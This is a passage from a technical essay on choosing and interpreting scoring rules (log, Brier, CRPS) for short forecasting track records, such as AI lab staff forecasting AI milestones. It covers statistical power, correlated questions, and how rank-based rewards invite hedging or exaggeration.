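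The log score penalises exaggerating more than hedging, but a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% still gets the best expected score by reporting 70%. Young, in *Scoring Rules*, suggests that the asymmetry may tempt forecasters to err on the side of caution, which would lower their expected score. Being unsure of the probability isn't a reason to hedge either. Someone who thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 60% or 80% should still say 70%, because the expected log score depends only on the average of the two.

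Even the extra penalty for exaggerating depends on measuring errors in percentage points. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Saying 50% divides those odds by 2.33, while saying 90% multiplies them by 3.86, so 90% is further off in odds. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 2.33 would say 84.5% and have an expected log score of 0.677, better than the 0.693 for saying 50%.

### Rare milestones

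The choice of rule matters most for unlikely events. Suppose there are twenty independent milestones, each with a 5% chance of happening this year. An honest forecaster says 5% for each, and an overconfident one says 0.1%. These are their total scores in the two likeliest cases:

| Milestones reached | Chance | Log, honest | Log, overconfident | Brier, honest | Brier, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
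| None | 36% | 1.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| One | 38% | 3.97 | 6.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If one milestone happens, that miss accounts for almost all of the overconfident forecaster's log score, and its penalty is as large as the total penalty for answering 50% on ten questions. The two forecasters' Brier scores are nearly the same whether or not a milestone happens.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how little the Brier score rewards skill on rare events. Half of the questions are coin flips and half have a 5% chance of yes. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10, which is better. Under the log score the two would be almost level, at 0.347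 and 0.338, if the second forecaster improves by correctly giving 82% to half of the coin flips and 18% to the rest.

The log score's harshness becomes a problem when judges resolve questions wrongly. Suppose an employee correctly gives a milestone a 0.1% chance, but judges record the wrong answer 2% of the time. The chance of a recorded yes is then 2.1%. Reporting 0.1% instead of 2.1% worsens the expected log score by 0.044 per question and the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. Paleka and colleagues show that if all true probabilities are equally common and 5% of answers are wrong, a forecaster can improve their average log score by never going below 9% or above 91%. Part of this apparent hedging is an honest forecast of what the judges will record. Judges probably make more errors on vague milestones, such as "replaces a junior researcher", than on most questions.

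### Capping the log score

A company may want to cap the log score's penalty so that one miss can't decide a track record. But a cap makes the score improper, as it did in the FluSight influenza challenge, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence that something won't happen. This affects even some probabilities above the one at which the penalty stops growing. Suppose the cap is 6.91, the penalty for giving 0.1% to something that happens. An employee who believes a milestone has a 0.2% chance has an expected penalty of 0.0144 for reporting 0.2% and 0.0138 for reporting zero. Reporting zero brings no penalty if the milestone doesn't happen and only 6.91 if it does. Rounding down to zero improves the expected score for any belief below about 0.27%, which is e times the probability at the cap. With FluSight's cap of ten, the threshold is about 1 in 8,100. *AlphaBet* (Ye,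 Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to forecast, also notes that putting a floor under the probabilities in the log score makes it improper.

Metaculus avoids the problem by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the penalty can't exceed 6.91. Forecasters whose beliefs are within those limits still do best by reporting them, but someone who believes 0.05% does best by entering 0.1%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which studies AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, uses limits of one in a million and also tests proper rules whose penalties are bounded without such limits. Under one of them, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is twice the penalty for giving 100% to something that doesn't. A company could use such a rule if it cared more about missing a dangerous capability than about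 a false alarm.

Other ways of softening a score also reward exaggerated confidence. FluSight once counted the probability that a forecaster gave to neighbouring weeks as well as to the right one. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019) gives an example in which a forecaster thinks an epidemic is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5, and the score counts one week on either side. Reporting those probabilities honestly has an expected penalty of 0.27, while claiming certainty about week 4 has an expected penalty of zero. A company that counted milestone dates as correct "within six months" would create the same incentive.

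Standardising scores can be worse, because it can change which forecast scores best. Ye and colleagues show this for language model training, where methods often divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. A company would have the same problem if it did this on each question to make hard and easy questions count equally. Suppose half of a large staff says 5% and the other half says 15%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.01 if it is no, so dividing by it multiplies the weight of errors on a no by nine relative to errors on a yes. An employee who believes the probability is 10% would then get the best expected score by reporting 1.2%.

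### Log score or CRPS for a track record

Metaculus' staff chose the log score over the Brier score because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, and they particularly want to forecast rare events with large consequences. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters.

For dates and quantities, the log score has the advantage of not depending on units. Buchweitz and colleagues describe two equally skilled forecasters, each better at a different task. They tie under the log score, but the CRPS favors the one who is better at the task with the larger scale.

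The log score is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability (or density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticises the CRPS for favouring outcomes near the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave them little probability. Suppose an employee thinks a milestone will arrive in one to three years if current methods are enough, and otherwise in seven to nine, with a 50% chance of each and all dates within each period equally likely. If it arrives after two years, the CRPS is 1.58. If it arrives after five years, which the employee had ruled out, the CRPS is better, at 1.33, but the log score is infinite.

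Because the log score is local, however, it gives no credit for probability placed near the actual outcome. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, two forecasts fell far short of a count of 190. The narrower forecast was closer and had the better weighted interval score, but the wider one had the better log score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better). If the count were hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds with the wider forecast and 128 with the narrower one. Bracher and colleagues therefore find sensitivity to distance useful for such decisions, but think the log score may be more appropriate when a single misguided forecast could have severe consequences.

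Metaculus surveyed its users about this choice for continuous questions. Many found it counterintuitive that a local score gives no credit for being close, but overall opinion was fairly split, and Metaculus kept its local score. In a discussion of its AI forecasts' performance, Metaculus staff wrote that local rules have more appealing theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice. They were comparing a plain median of users' forecasts on 88 AI questions with a version that pushes forecasts towards extremes. The two had similar CRPS results (0.096 and 0.103), but the median did better on the log score. The staff attributed this to the forecasts already being overconfident, which pushing them further had made worse.

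When lab staff have only a few resolved forecasts of dates or quantities, the CRPS is the better main score. The log score's extra noise is a serious drawback with so few forecasts, and it also requires a full density, when most people give only a few percentiles. Where staff have given full distributions, the log score should be published beside the CRPS. For yes-or-no questions, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

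The company should choose its main rule before anyone forecasts, based on how it will use the forecasts. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same advice, especially for small samples, after showing that changing one parameter of the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. If the main purpose is early warning of unlikely but dangerous capabilities, the log score with limited forecasts is better, because under the Brier score an employee who says 0.1% when the right probability is 5% loses almost nothing.

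## How often a short track record ranks the wrong forecaster first

Even with a proper scoring rule, the worse forecaster can rank first by luck. After five or ten questions have resolved, an employee whose probabilities are exactly right may have a worse score than a colleague whose probabilities are far off.

### A 70% forecast against a 50% forecast

Suppose that every question has a 70% chance of resolving yes, independently of the others. Forecaster A says 70% each time and forecaster B says 50%. When a question resolves yes, A's Brier score is better than B's by 0.16 (0.09 against 0.25). When it resolves no, A's score is worse by 0.24 (0.49 against 0.25). A therefore beats B only if more than 60% of the questions resolve yes, and they tie at 60%.

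The table shows how often this happens. It also includes C, who always says 90% and beats A if more than 80% of the questions resolve yes.

| Questions | A beats B | A and B tie | B beats A | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 31% | 16% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 77% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 50 | 92% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

B's expected score is 0.04 worse than A's on every question, and B comes out ahead only when unusually many questions resolve no, which nobody can know in advance. The chance of such an upset therefore gives A no reason to hedge, unless a reward depends on rank. It doesn't favour hedging over exaggerating either, since C is also wrong by 20 points and beats A about as often as B does.

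Under the log score, A needs 60.3% of the questions to resolve yes to beat B, so the ties in the table become wins for B. B then beats A 47% of the time over five questions and 35% over ten.

When outcomes are nearly certain, a short record favors exaggerating over hedging. Suppose each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes. Someone who says 100% beats the honest forecaster on the Brier score if every question resolves yes, which happens 59% of the time with five questions and 35% with ten. Someone who hedges to 80% wins only 41% and 26% of the time, even though both have an expected score 0.01 per question worse than the honest forecaster's. The same is true of milestones with a 10% chance, if one person says 0% and another 20%. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* makes this point about forecasters who are rightly less confident than the crowd. They gain in the long run,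 but on a small set of questions the most common result is that they look worse.

A ranking based on only a few questions can put less informed forecasters ahead of better informed ones. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists several sets of probabilities for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, work out at 0.295 for the Las Vegas betting odds and 0.302 for the statistics website FiveThirtyEight. An imaginary fan who gave the Washington Nationals a 60 to 80% chance in every game scores 0.274, and always forecasting 50% scores best, at 0.250.

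### How many questions it takes

The number of questions needed to show that A is better than B depends partly on how much the difference between their scores varies. On one question, the difference is either 0.16 in A's favour or 0.24 in B's. These values are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.183. The standard error of the average difference over n questions is 0.183/√n.

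A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For A to pass this test 80% of the time, the expected gap must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving 0.04 = 2.80 × 0.183/√n gives about 165 questions. With 50 questions, A would have about a one-in-three chance of passing. The log score would need slightly more questions, about 175.

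Most colleagues will differ by less than 20 points. If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by d, the expected gap is d² and the standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. The number of questions needed is then about

31 × p(1 − p) / d²

When the true probability is 70%, it takes about 660 questions to detect an error of ten percentage points and about 2,600 to detect an error of five.

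Nikos Bosse, then at Metaculus, studied more varied questions in a simulation for the Metaculus Journal. Each of his 1,000 runs had 1,000 independent questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities, and four others reported them with random errors of different sizes. Bosse added the errors to the logarithm of the odds, because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change in confidence than moving from 50% to 55%. The noisiest forecaster typically turned a true probability of 70% into a forecast between 46% and 86%. For a forecaster with half as much noise, the range was 59% to 79%.

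The perfect forecaster's average log score was 0.501 and the noisiest one's was 0.581. Over 50 questions, the noisiest still beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time, and the one half as noisy did so about 24% of the time. If the average gap is roughly normally distributed, those rates would be about 27% and 38% with only ten questions. Detecting a significant difference from the perfect forecaster 80% of the time would take about 200 questions for the noisiest forecaster and nearly 800 for the one half as noisy. Bosse also pointed out that even when two forecasters are equally good, one of them will rank first.

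A cleverer way of combining the scores can't remove the problem. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, define accuracy by the average squared distance between a person's probabilities and the true ones. They then ask how many independent events it takes to choose, from n forecasters, one whose accuracy is within ε of the best. They prove that any method that succeeds at least seven times in eight needs, in the worst case, at least

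C log(n) / ε²

events, where C is a constant, even if everyone reports honestly. Halving ε therefore quadruples the minimum. Simply choosing the best total Brier score needs at most 2 log(n/δ)/ε² events, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, so it is already close to the best possible method. For ten employees, a margin of 0.04 and a 10% chance of failure, this guarantee requires about 5,800 events.

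That is far more than 165 because the guarantee has to cover very bold forecasters. Suppose events have a 52% chance, Alice always says 100% and Bob always says 0%. Alice's expected Brier score is better by 0.04, the same gap as between A and B. But on each question their scores differ by a full point in favor of whoever was right, so Alice would need about 4,900 questions for an 80% chance of a significant lead.

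FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes over 1,000 hard questions to distinguish a good forecaster from a great one. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems, had AI agents write enough questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used 1,499 of them to compare five combinations of AI models. They checked the ranking by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and ranking the models again on each sample. Gemini 3 Pro, with a Brier score of 0.134, came first in all 10,000 samples, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.149. By contrast, *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes another benchmark for AI forecasters, calls the statistical power of its 50-round evaluation marginal. An AI lab can't generate enough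 questions this way to score its staff's milestone forecasts, because there aren't 1,499 separate AI milestones to ask about.

### Milestones that share a cause

All these figures assume independent questions, but AI milestones share causes, such as a new model that reaches several at once or a shortage of chips that delays them all. If the score differences on n questions all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is only as reliable as the average of

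n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.2, it is 20/4.8, or about 4. Adding questions hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. An effective sample of 165 would require a correlation below about 0.006.

Suppose that progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that 90% of milestones resolve yes in a fast year and 50% in a slow year. Each milestone then has a 70% chance of resolving yes, and the correlation between any two is 0.19. A says 70%, which is the correct probability given what anyone can know beforehand. With 20 questions, B's constant 50% beats A 37% of the time, up from 11% when the questions were independent. With 100 questions, B wins 49% of the time, because with that many questions B almost always wins in a slow year. A still has the better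 expected score, because A leads by an average of 0.12 per question in a fast year, while B leads by only 0.04 in a slow year.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. A hidden cause gives every event the same chance of happening, either 25% or 75%, with equal probability. The perfect forecaster says 50% throughout. One rival always says 25% and another always says 75%, and with enough events one of them is bound to look better than the perfect forecaster. If the events are perfectly correlated, so that all happen or none do, a good forecaster can't be identified from any number of them, because they amount to a single event.

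The problem is more manageable if the dependence stays within small groups. If m events come in separate groups of b perfectly correlated events, they provide only as much information as m/b independent events. More generally, Frongillo and colleagues let each event depend strongly on up to b events, counting itself, while all the others together can shift its probability only slightly. They prove that a method for choosing a winner still works with a number of events proportional to b² log(n)/ε², so groups of five raise the number that guarantees success by a factor of 25. For an accuracy margin ε of 0.1, however, the shift from all the other events must be less than half a percentage point. In the example of fast and slow years, the other results can shift a milestone's probability by almost 20 points, so the guarantee doesn't apply however many events there are.

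Spreading the questions over several years should help more than adding questions about the same year. If 20 questions are split evenly across five years, with a correlation of 0.2 within each year and none between years, the effective sample size is 12.5. That figure is optimistic for AI, because one fast year may well follow another.

### Asking everyone the same questions

A company can at least avoid adding noise by asking everyone the same questions at the same time and comparing their scores question by question. These paired differences remove most of the luck that two people share. Suppose the true probability is always 70%, and one employee says 70% while another says 80%. If both answer the same questions, they need about 660 to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. If they answer different questions, each needs about 8,600, even assuming that neither gets harder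 questions.

In 2024 Metaculus ran a contest in which AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters answered identical questions without seeing each other's forecasts. One bot, mf-bot-3, was 40th on the general leaderboard in September 2024 but first in the paired comparison with the professionals. It had lost 383 points for giving a 1% chance to a song that went on to win a music award. The paired comparison left that question out because the professionals hadn't forecast it. Metaculus attributes such differences between the rankings mostly to noise.

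Pairing doesn't remove the need for many questions. At the end of 2024, the bot team trailed the professionals by 8.9 points per question. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the 95% confidence interval ran from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead, so even that gap was not statistically significant. In the summer 2026 contest, the professionals led the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. The contest therefore has no clear winner, although it doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good.

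If a company compares each of 100 equally skilled employees with the group average at the 5% significance level, about five will look significantly better or worse by chance. It can reduce this risk by naming the few comparisons it cares about before the questions resolve, or by applying a stricter threshold to every comparison.

### Adjusting for difficult questions

Staff join, leave and skip questions, so a company can't always compare people on the same set. The alternative is to adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula that the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench uses:

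adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty

Suppose one question had an average Brier score of 0.40 among all staff and another had 0.10. Employee X answered only the first and scored 0.35, and Y answered only the second and scored 0.12. Y has the better (lower) raw score. To adjust for difficulty, we subtract each question's average score and add back 0.25, the mean of the two averages. The adjusted scores are 0.20 for X and 0.27 for Y, so X moves ahead. The adjusted score stays proper as long as forecasters can't influence the difficulty estimate.

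The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks, the institute asks 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions" about regularly published figures such as share prices, and half are "market questions" from prediction platforms. The institute tested its score adjustment in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true skill. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true skill ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

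The adjustment relies on some overlap in the questions forecasters answer. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, acknowledge that the AI model GPT-4.5 answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024. The comparison between the two therefore depends entirely on other models that answered some of the same questions as one or the other. With a small staff and ten milestones, an indirect comparison like this could depend on one or two people.

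It also assumes that a hard question worsens everyone's score by the same amount. Dominus checked this on ForecastBench's market questions, where difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. When that score was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 worse, so subtracting the full 0.10 gives too much credit to people who answered hard questions. This barely affected the superforecasters' result because their questions happened to be a balanced mix.

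ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as 100% × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The conversion doesn't change anyone's rank, but a company shouldn't pay bonuses in proportion to the index, because that would reward exaggeration, most strongly when few questions have resolved. With one question, the index is the same as the naive rule, so someone who believes an event is 70% likely does best by reporting 100%. With five independent questions, each believed to be 70% likely, the best report is about 76%, and with ten it is about 72%.

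### Reversals on ForecastBench

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By 13 April, three of them had fallen below it as more questions resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the earlier result "noise in a small sample". Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in AI systems ranking lower, but the reversal is documented.

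The preliminary leaderboard counts only dataset questions, and a system can join once at least 225 of its forecasts on them have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits them. No lab employee will have nearly that many resolved forecasts, yet even that number wasn't enough to keep the order of closely matched forecasters stable. Systems must wait 50 days to join the main leaderboard. Even then, according to Dominus, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

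Later results favored the AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard by July. On the main leaderboard, the institute could not distinguish several systems from the superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.41. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The April reversal showed that the March ranking was premature, but it was not evidence that AI systems would stay behind.

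Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the July comparison measures improving AI systems against human forecasts from 2024. The institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The human record is also short: Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions. The superforecasters' published index on those questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. The index includes the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen. A company that publishes adjusted scores should therefore compare people only by scores from the same date.

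### Several deadlines for one milestone

Asking about several deadlines or thresholds for each milestone looks like an easy way to get more questions. But if an AI system passes 90% on a benchmark, it has also passed 80% and 70%. Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N such questions a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Under the formula, a group of three counts as 1.5 questions, a group of six as 2.4 and a group of 64 as about 6. Five milestones with four deadlines each would count as 9.3 questions instead of 20, before allowing for causes the milestones share. The formula is a judgement, and Metaculus says people could reasonably choose other weights.

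The weights can change a ranking considerably. When Metaculus applied them to its bot tournament, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three bad misses on geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th despite having forecast more than 100 questions. A company should set the weights before it knows any outcomes, as Metaculus planned to do from its next tournament. It should also calculate standard errors from the weighted number of questions, not the raw number.

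### Shrinking short records towards the average

After ten questions, the employee with the best score has probably been both good and lucky. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking each record towards the group average:

estimated lead = observed lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true skill among the staff, σ is the standard deviation of luck on a single question, and n is the number of questions. Suppose τ is 0.02 and σ is 0.15 on the Brier scale. If an employee is 0.05 ahead of the average after ten questions, their estimated true lead is 0.0075, or 15% of the observed lead. With the same observed lead after 200 questions, the estimate would be 78% of it.

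Shrinkage can change the order of forecasters only when some have answered more questions than others. For example, a newcomer's lead of 0.06 after five questions shrinks to an estimated 0.005, while a colleague's lead of 0.03 after 40 questions shrinks to 0.012. The colleague is therefore the safer choice, even though the newcomer's average is better.

A company with only a few resolved milestones can't estimate the formula's τ well, and if it ignores correlation it will shrink too little. With an effective sample size of 4 instead of 10, the employee above would keep 7% of the lead. The adjustment also doesn't correct for luck that the whole group shares. If progress is fast one year, scores will improve for everyone who expected early dates, and so will the group average.

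### Testing while questions are still resolving

Milestones resolve one at a time, and people will want to look at the scores after each one. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for these repeated checks, because it assumes the number of questions was fixed beforehand. If a company compares two equally good forecasters at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of questions, it has about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once.

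Choe and Ramdas' method stays valid no matter how often people check the scores or when they stop. It works like a bet in which someone starts with $1 and backs A as better than B in the 70% and 50% example. Each yes multiplies the money by 7/6 and each no multiplies it by 3/4. If A and B were equally good, 60% of the questions would resolve yes, and the bet would be fair, since 0.6 × 7/6 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning $1 into $40, so reaching $40 at any point is strong evidence that A is better.

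Statisticians call the running total an e-process. In this example, with a true probability of 70%, it typically takes about 170 questions to reach $40. Even if a lab employee has ten resolved milestones and all ten resolve yes, the best result for A, the bet would produce only $4.67. Reaching the target would take 24 yes answers in a row.

This simple bet tests whether A is ever better than B, given the results so far. Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is better on average, which is more useful to know. They also calculate a confidence interval for the average difference, and anyone can check this interval after every result. Their main method needs a bounded score, such as the Brier score. Unlike the older Diebold-Mariano test, it doesn't assume that conditions stay the same over time. They also have a version for forecasts made several steps ahead, which lab staff would need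 because their forecasts overlap for years. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to more than two forecasters and to the CRPS.

Choe and Ramdas applied their method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and found that the Las Vegas odds had been more accurate on average than FiveThirtyEight's probabilities. The interval consistently excluded zero only after about 10,000 games.

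## When the reward depends on rank, hedging and exaggerating can pay

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who want the best expected score. An employee may care more about coming first, because first place brings a prize, a promotion or a reputation for foresight. The forecast most likely to win can then be far from what the employee believes.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a one-question example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival thinks 90%. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so she now expects an 80% chance of winning. The change worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.012.

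In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

### Behind, level and ahead

Whether exaggerating helps depends on how far ahead or behind a forecaster is. Suppose an employee thinks an event has a 70% chance, and her only rival forecasts 50%. Her lead on the nine other questions they both answered is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 Brier points. (The standard deviation would be about that large if each of the nine events had a 70% chance and one person forecast 70% on all of them while the other forecast 50%.) The table shows which reported probability gives her the best chance of finishing first.

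| Expected lead on the other nine | Best report for winning | Chance of winning if honest | Chance with the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (behind) | 97% | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| 0 (level) | 72% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| +0.5 (ahead) | 61% | 84.4% | 85.1% |

For a report of r, the Brier scores for a yes and a no differ by 2r − 1, so a bolder report makes the total score vary more. Someone who is behind needs that variation to catch up, even if it worsens their average score, while someone who is ahead wants less of it.

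A leader can remove all variation in the lead by copying the rival's forecasts, because their scores then move together. MacKay switched to cautious probabilities to protect his lead in a football tournament, and noticed that his new numbers were almost exactly the bookmakers', which the colleague in second place had been using for his own forecasts. If the closest rival is very confident, a leader can therefore protect the lead by exaggerating instead of hedging.

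### A leader who knows more than her rivals

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) showed that a well-informed forecaster can have a reason to hedge before any question has resolved. Suppose she correctly believes that each of ten independent questions has a 90% chance of resolving yes, and her rival forecasts 50% on all of them. The table splits ties evenly between them.

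| Her report on every question | Expected Brier score per question | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 93.0% |
| 90% (honest) | 0.09 | 95.9% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 98.7% |
| 70% | 0.13 | 99.3% |
| 60% | 0.18 | 99.8% |

Reporting 70% instead of 90% worsens her expected score by 0.04 per question but cuts her chance of losing from 4.1% to 0.7%. She beats her rival if fewer than 30% of the questions resolve no when she reports 90%, or fewer than 40% when she reports 70%, so hedging never turns a win into a loss.

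In the theorem, each event is a flip of a biased coin. Everyone knows the size of the bias, which is equally likely to favour yes or no. One forecaster also knows which way each coin leans. The others don't, so they believe 50%, and everyone knows this. Monroe and colleagues prove that if all the forecasters report roughly what they believe, the informed one does better by reporting the midpoint between her belief and 50%, which is 70% if she believes 90%. In this example, which they say holds for 32 questions or more, "roughly" means that reports typically differ from beliefs by no more than about four percentage points. The contest therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately honest.

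Adding questions makes the incentive to hedge tiny but doesn't remove it, because the limits of 30% and 40% are shares of the questions and stay the same however many there are. With 50 questions, the honest forecaster would lose only about once in 22,000 contests, so even a small payment tied to her actual score should outweigh the gain from hedging. Hedging can matter much more in short contests. With three questions, the honest forecaster beats a rival who says 50% only if all three resolve yes, which has a 73% chance. If she says 70%, she also wins when one resolves no, which raises her chance of winning to 97%.

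If the rival also plays to win, the informed forecaster's best strategy can be quite different. With one question and one rival, she reports 100% for the likelier answer, and the rival picks 0% or 100% at random. With two questions and a belief of 60% on each, she never reports 60%. She says 50% on both with a probability of 37.5%, and otherwise says 100% on one, chosen at random, and 50% on the other. Monroe and colleagues leave the equilibrium for more than two questions as an open problem.

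They present their theorem as refuting a common belief that long contests make people honest, and quote Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, as saying that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". This is a little unfair to Aldous, whose sentence follows an explanation of why honest reports minimize the expected score and is correct for that purpose. Later in the paper, he notes that players who only want to win will not report truthfully. The two papers disagree less than the quotation suggests, because they assume forecasters with different aims.

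### When two rivals are roughly honest

Monroe and colleagues also prove that honest reports are nearly best when two forecasters are well matched. Near the middle of a normal curve, the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. In the "level" row of the first table, for example, the best report for a belief of 70% is 72%.

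The theorem requires each forecaster to be uncertain about the other's reports and to have roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. It also requires the difference between their total scores to have a standard deviation above 4. Ten independent questions are too few, because the two scores on any question differ by at most 1, which limits the standard deviation to 3.2. Two well-matched employees forecasting ten milestones may still report nearly honestly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

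Adding questions helps only while the rivals are evenly matched. If one is slightly better, that forecaster pulls ahead over a long contest and again has a lead to protect.

### A crowded field

A good forecaster with many rivals usually has to exaggerate to win, because she must beat the luckiest of them. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

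Aldous explains this with a case in which every question has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 25 in total. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random averages a worse 29, but with a standard deviation of 1.83. Among 300 such contestants, Aldous expects a few to score about 23 by luck, so the perfect forecaster has almost no chance of winning unless she reports bolder forecasts than she believes. The effect weakens when nobody is close to perfect. When contestants' errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, the more accurate ones won more often, though still less often than he thought people would guess.

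Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, study contests in which everyone has the same information. They prove that with enough forecasters, everyone reports either 0 or 100% in any stable outcome, meaning one where nobody can improve their chance of winning by changing their report. If ten colleagues all believe a milestone has a 70% chance, the stable outcome is that seven say 100% and three say 0%, which gives each a 10% chance of winning. The average of the ten reports is still 70%, so a company could learn what the group believes even though no individual reported it.

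The theorem predicts that forecasters will report only 0 or 100% when their number exceeds one divided by the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes. If each question is independent and has a 70% probability, this takes four people for one question, 38 for three and about 169,000 for ten. A laboratory that ranks its staff on ten such milestones has far fewer forecasters than that, but the pressure to exaggerate can begin in much smaller groups.

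### Bonuses and transformed scores

Even without rivals, a reward can distort forecasts if it isn't proportional to the score. MacKay warns against bonuses for reaching a threshold. Suppose an employee believes each of ten independent events has a 70% chance of happening. If the company sets an easy target, such as an average Brier score below 0.25, the employee has a 65% chance of getting the bonus by reporting 70% and an 85% chance by hedging to 60%. With a harder target of below 0.10, the employee has a 3% chance by reporting 70% and a 15% chance by exaggerating to 90%.

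The Forecasting Research Institute's Brier Index, which uses the square root of the average Brier score, has a milder version of this problem. It works like the naive rule for one question and still rewards exaggeration for two. With two independent questions, each believed to be 70% likely, the expected root is 0.436 for honest reports and 0.387 for reports of 100%. (Lower is better before the institute converts the root into its index.) If the employee says 100% twice, the first miss raises the root from 0 to 0.71, but the second adds only 0.29. The square root therefore penalizes large total errors relatively less than the Brier score does.

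Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper. After readers objected, they withdrew the claim in March 2026 and gave three reasons why the error mattered little. First, with ten independent questions, the best report is already close to the honest one. Second, ForecastBench evaluates each AI model on hundreds of questions from many fields. Third, the ranking is the same as under the Brier score, because the institute takes the root only after averaging.

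This is a good defence of ForecastBench, but it wouldn't apply to a laboratory that paid staff according to their index on a few related milestones. If ten milestones all resolve the same way, they act as one question, and someone who believes 70% again does best by reporting 100%. The unchanged ranking doesn't help either if staff are competing for first place.

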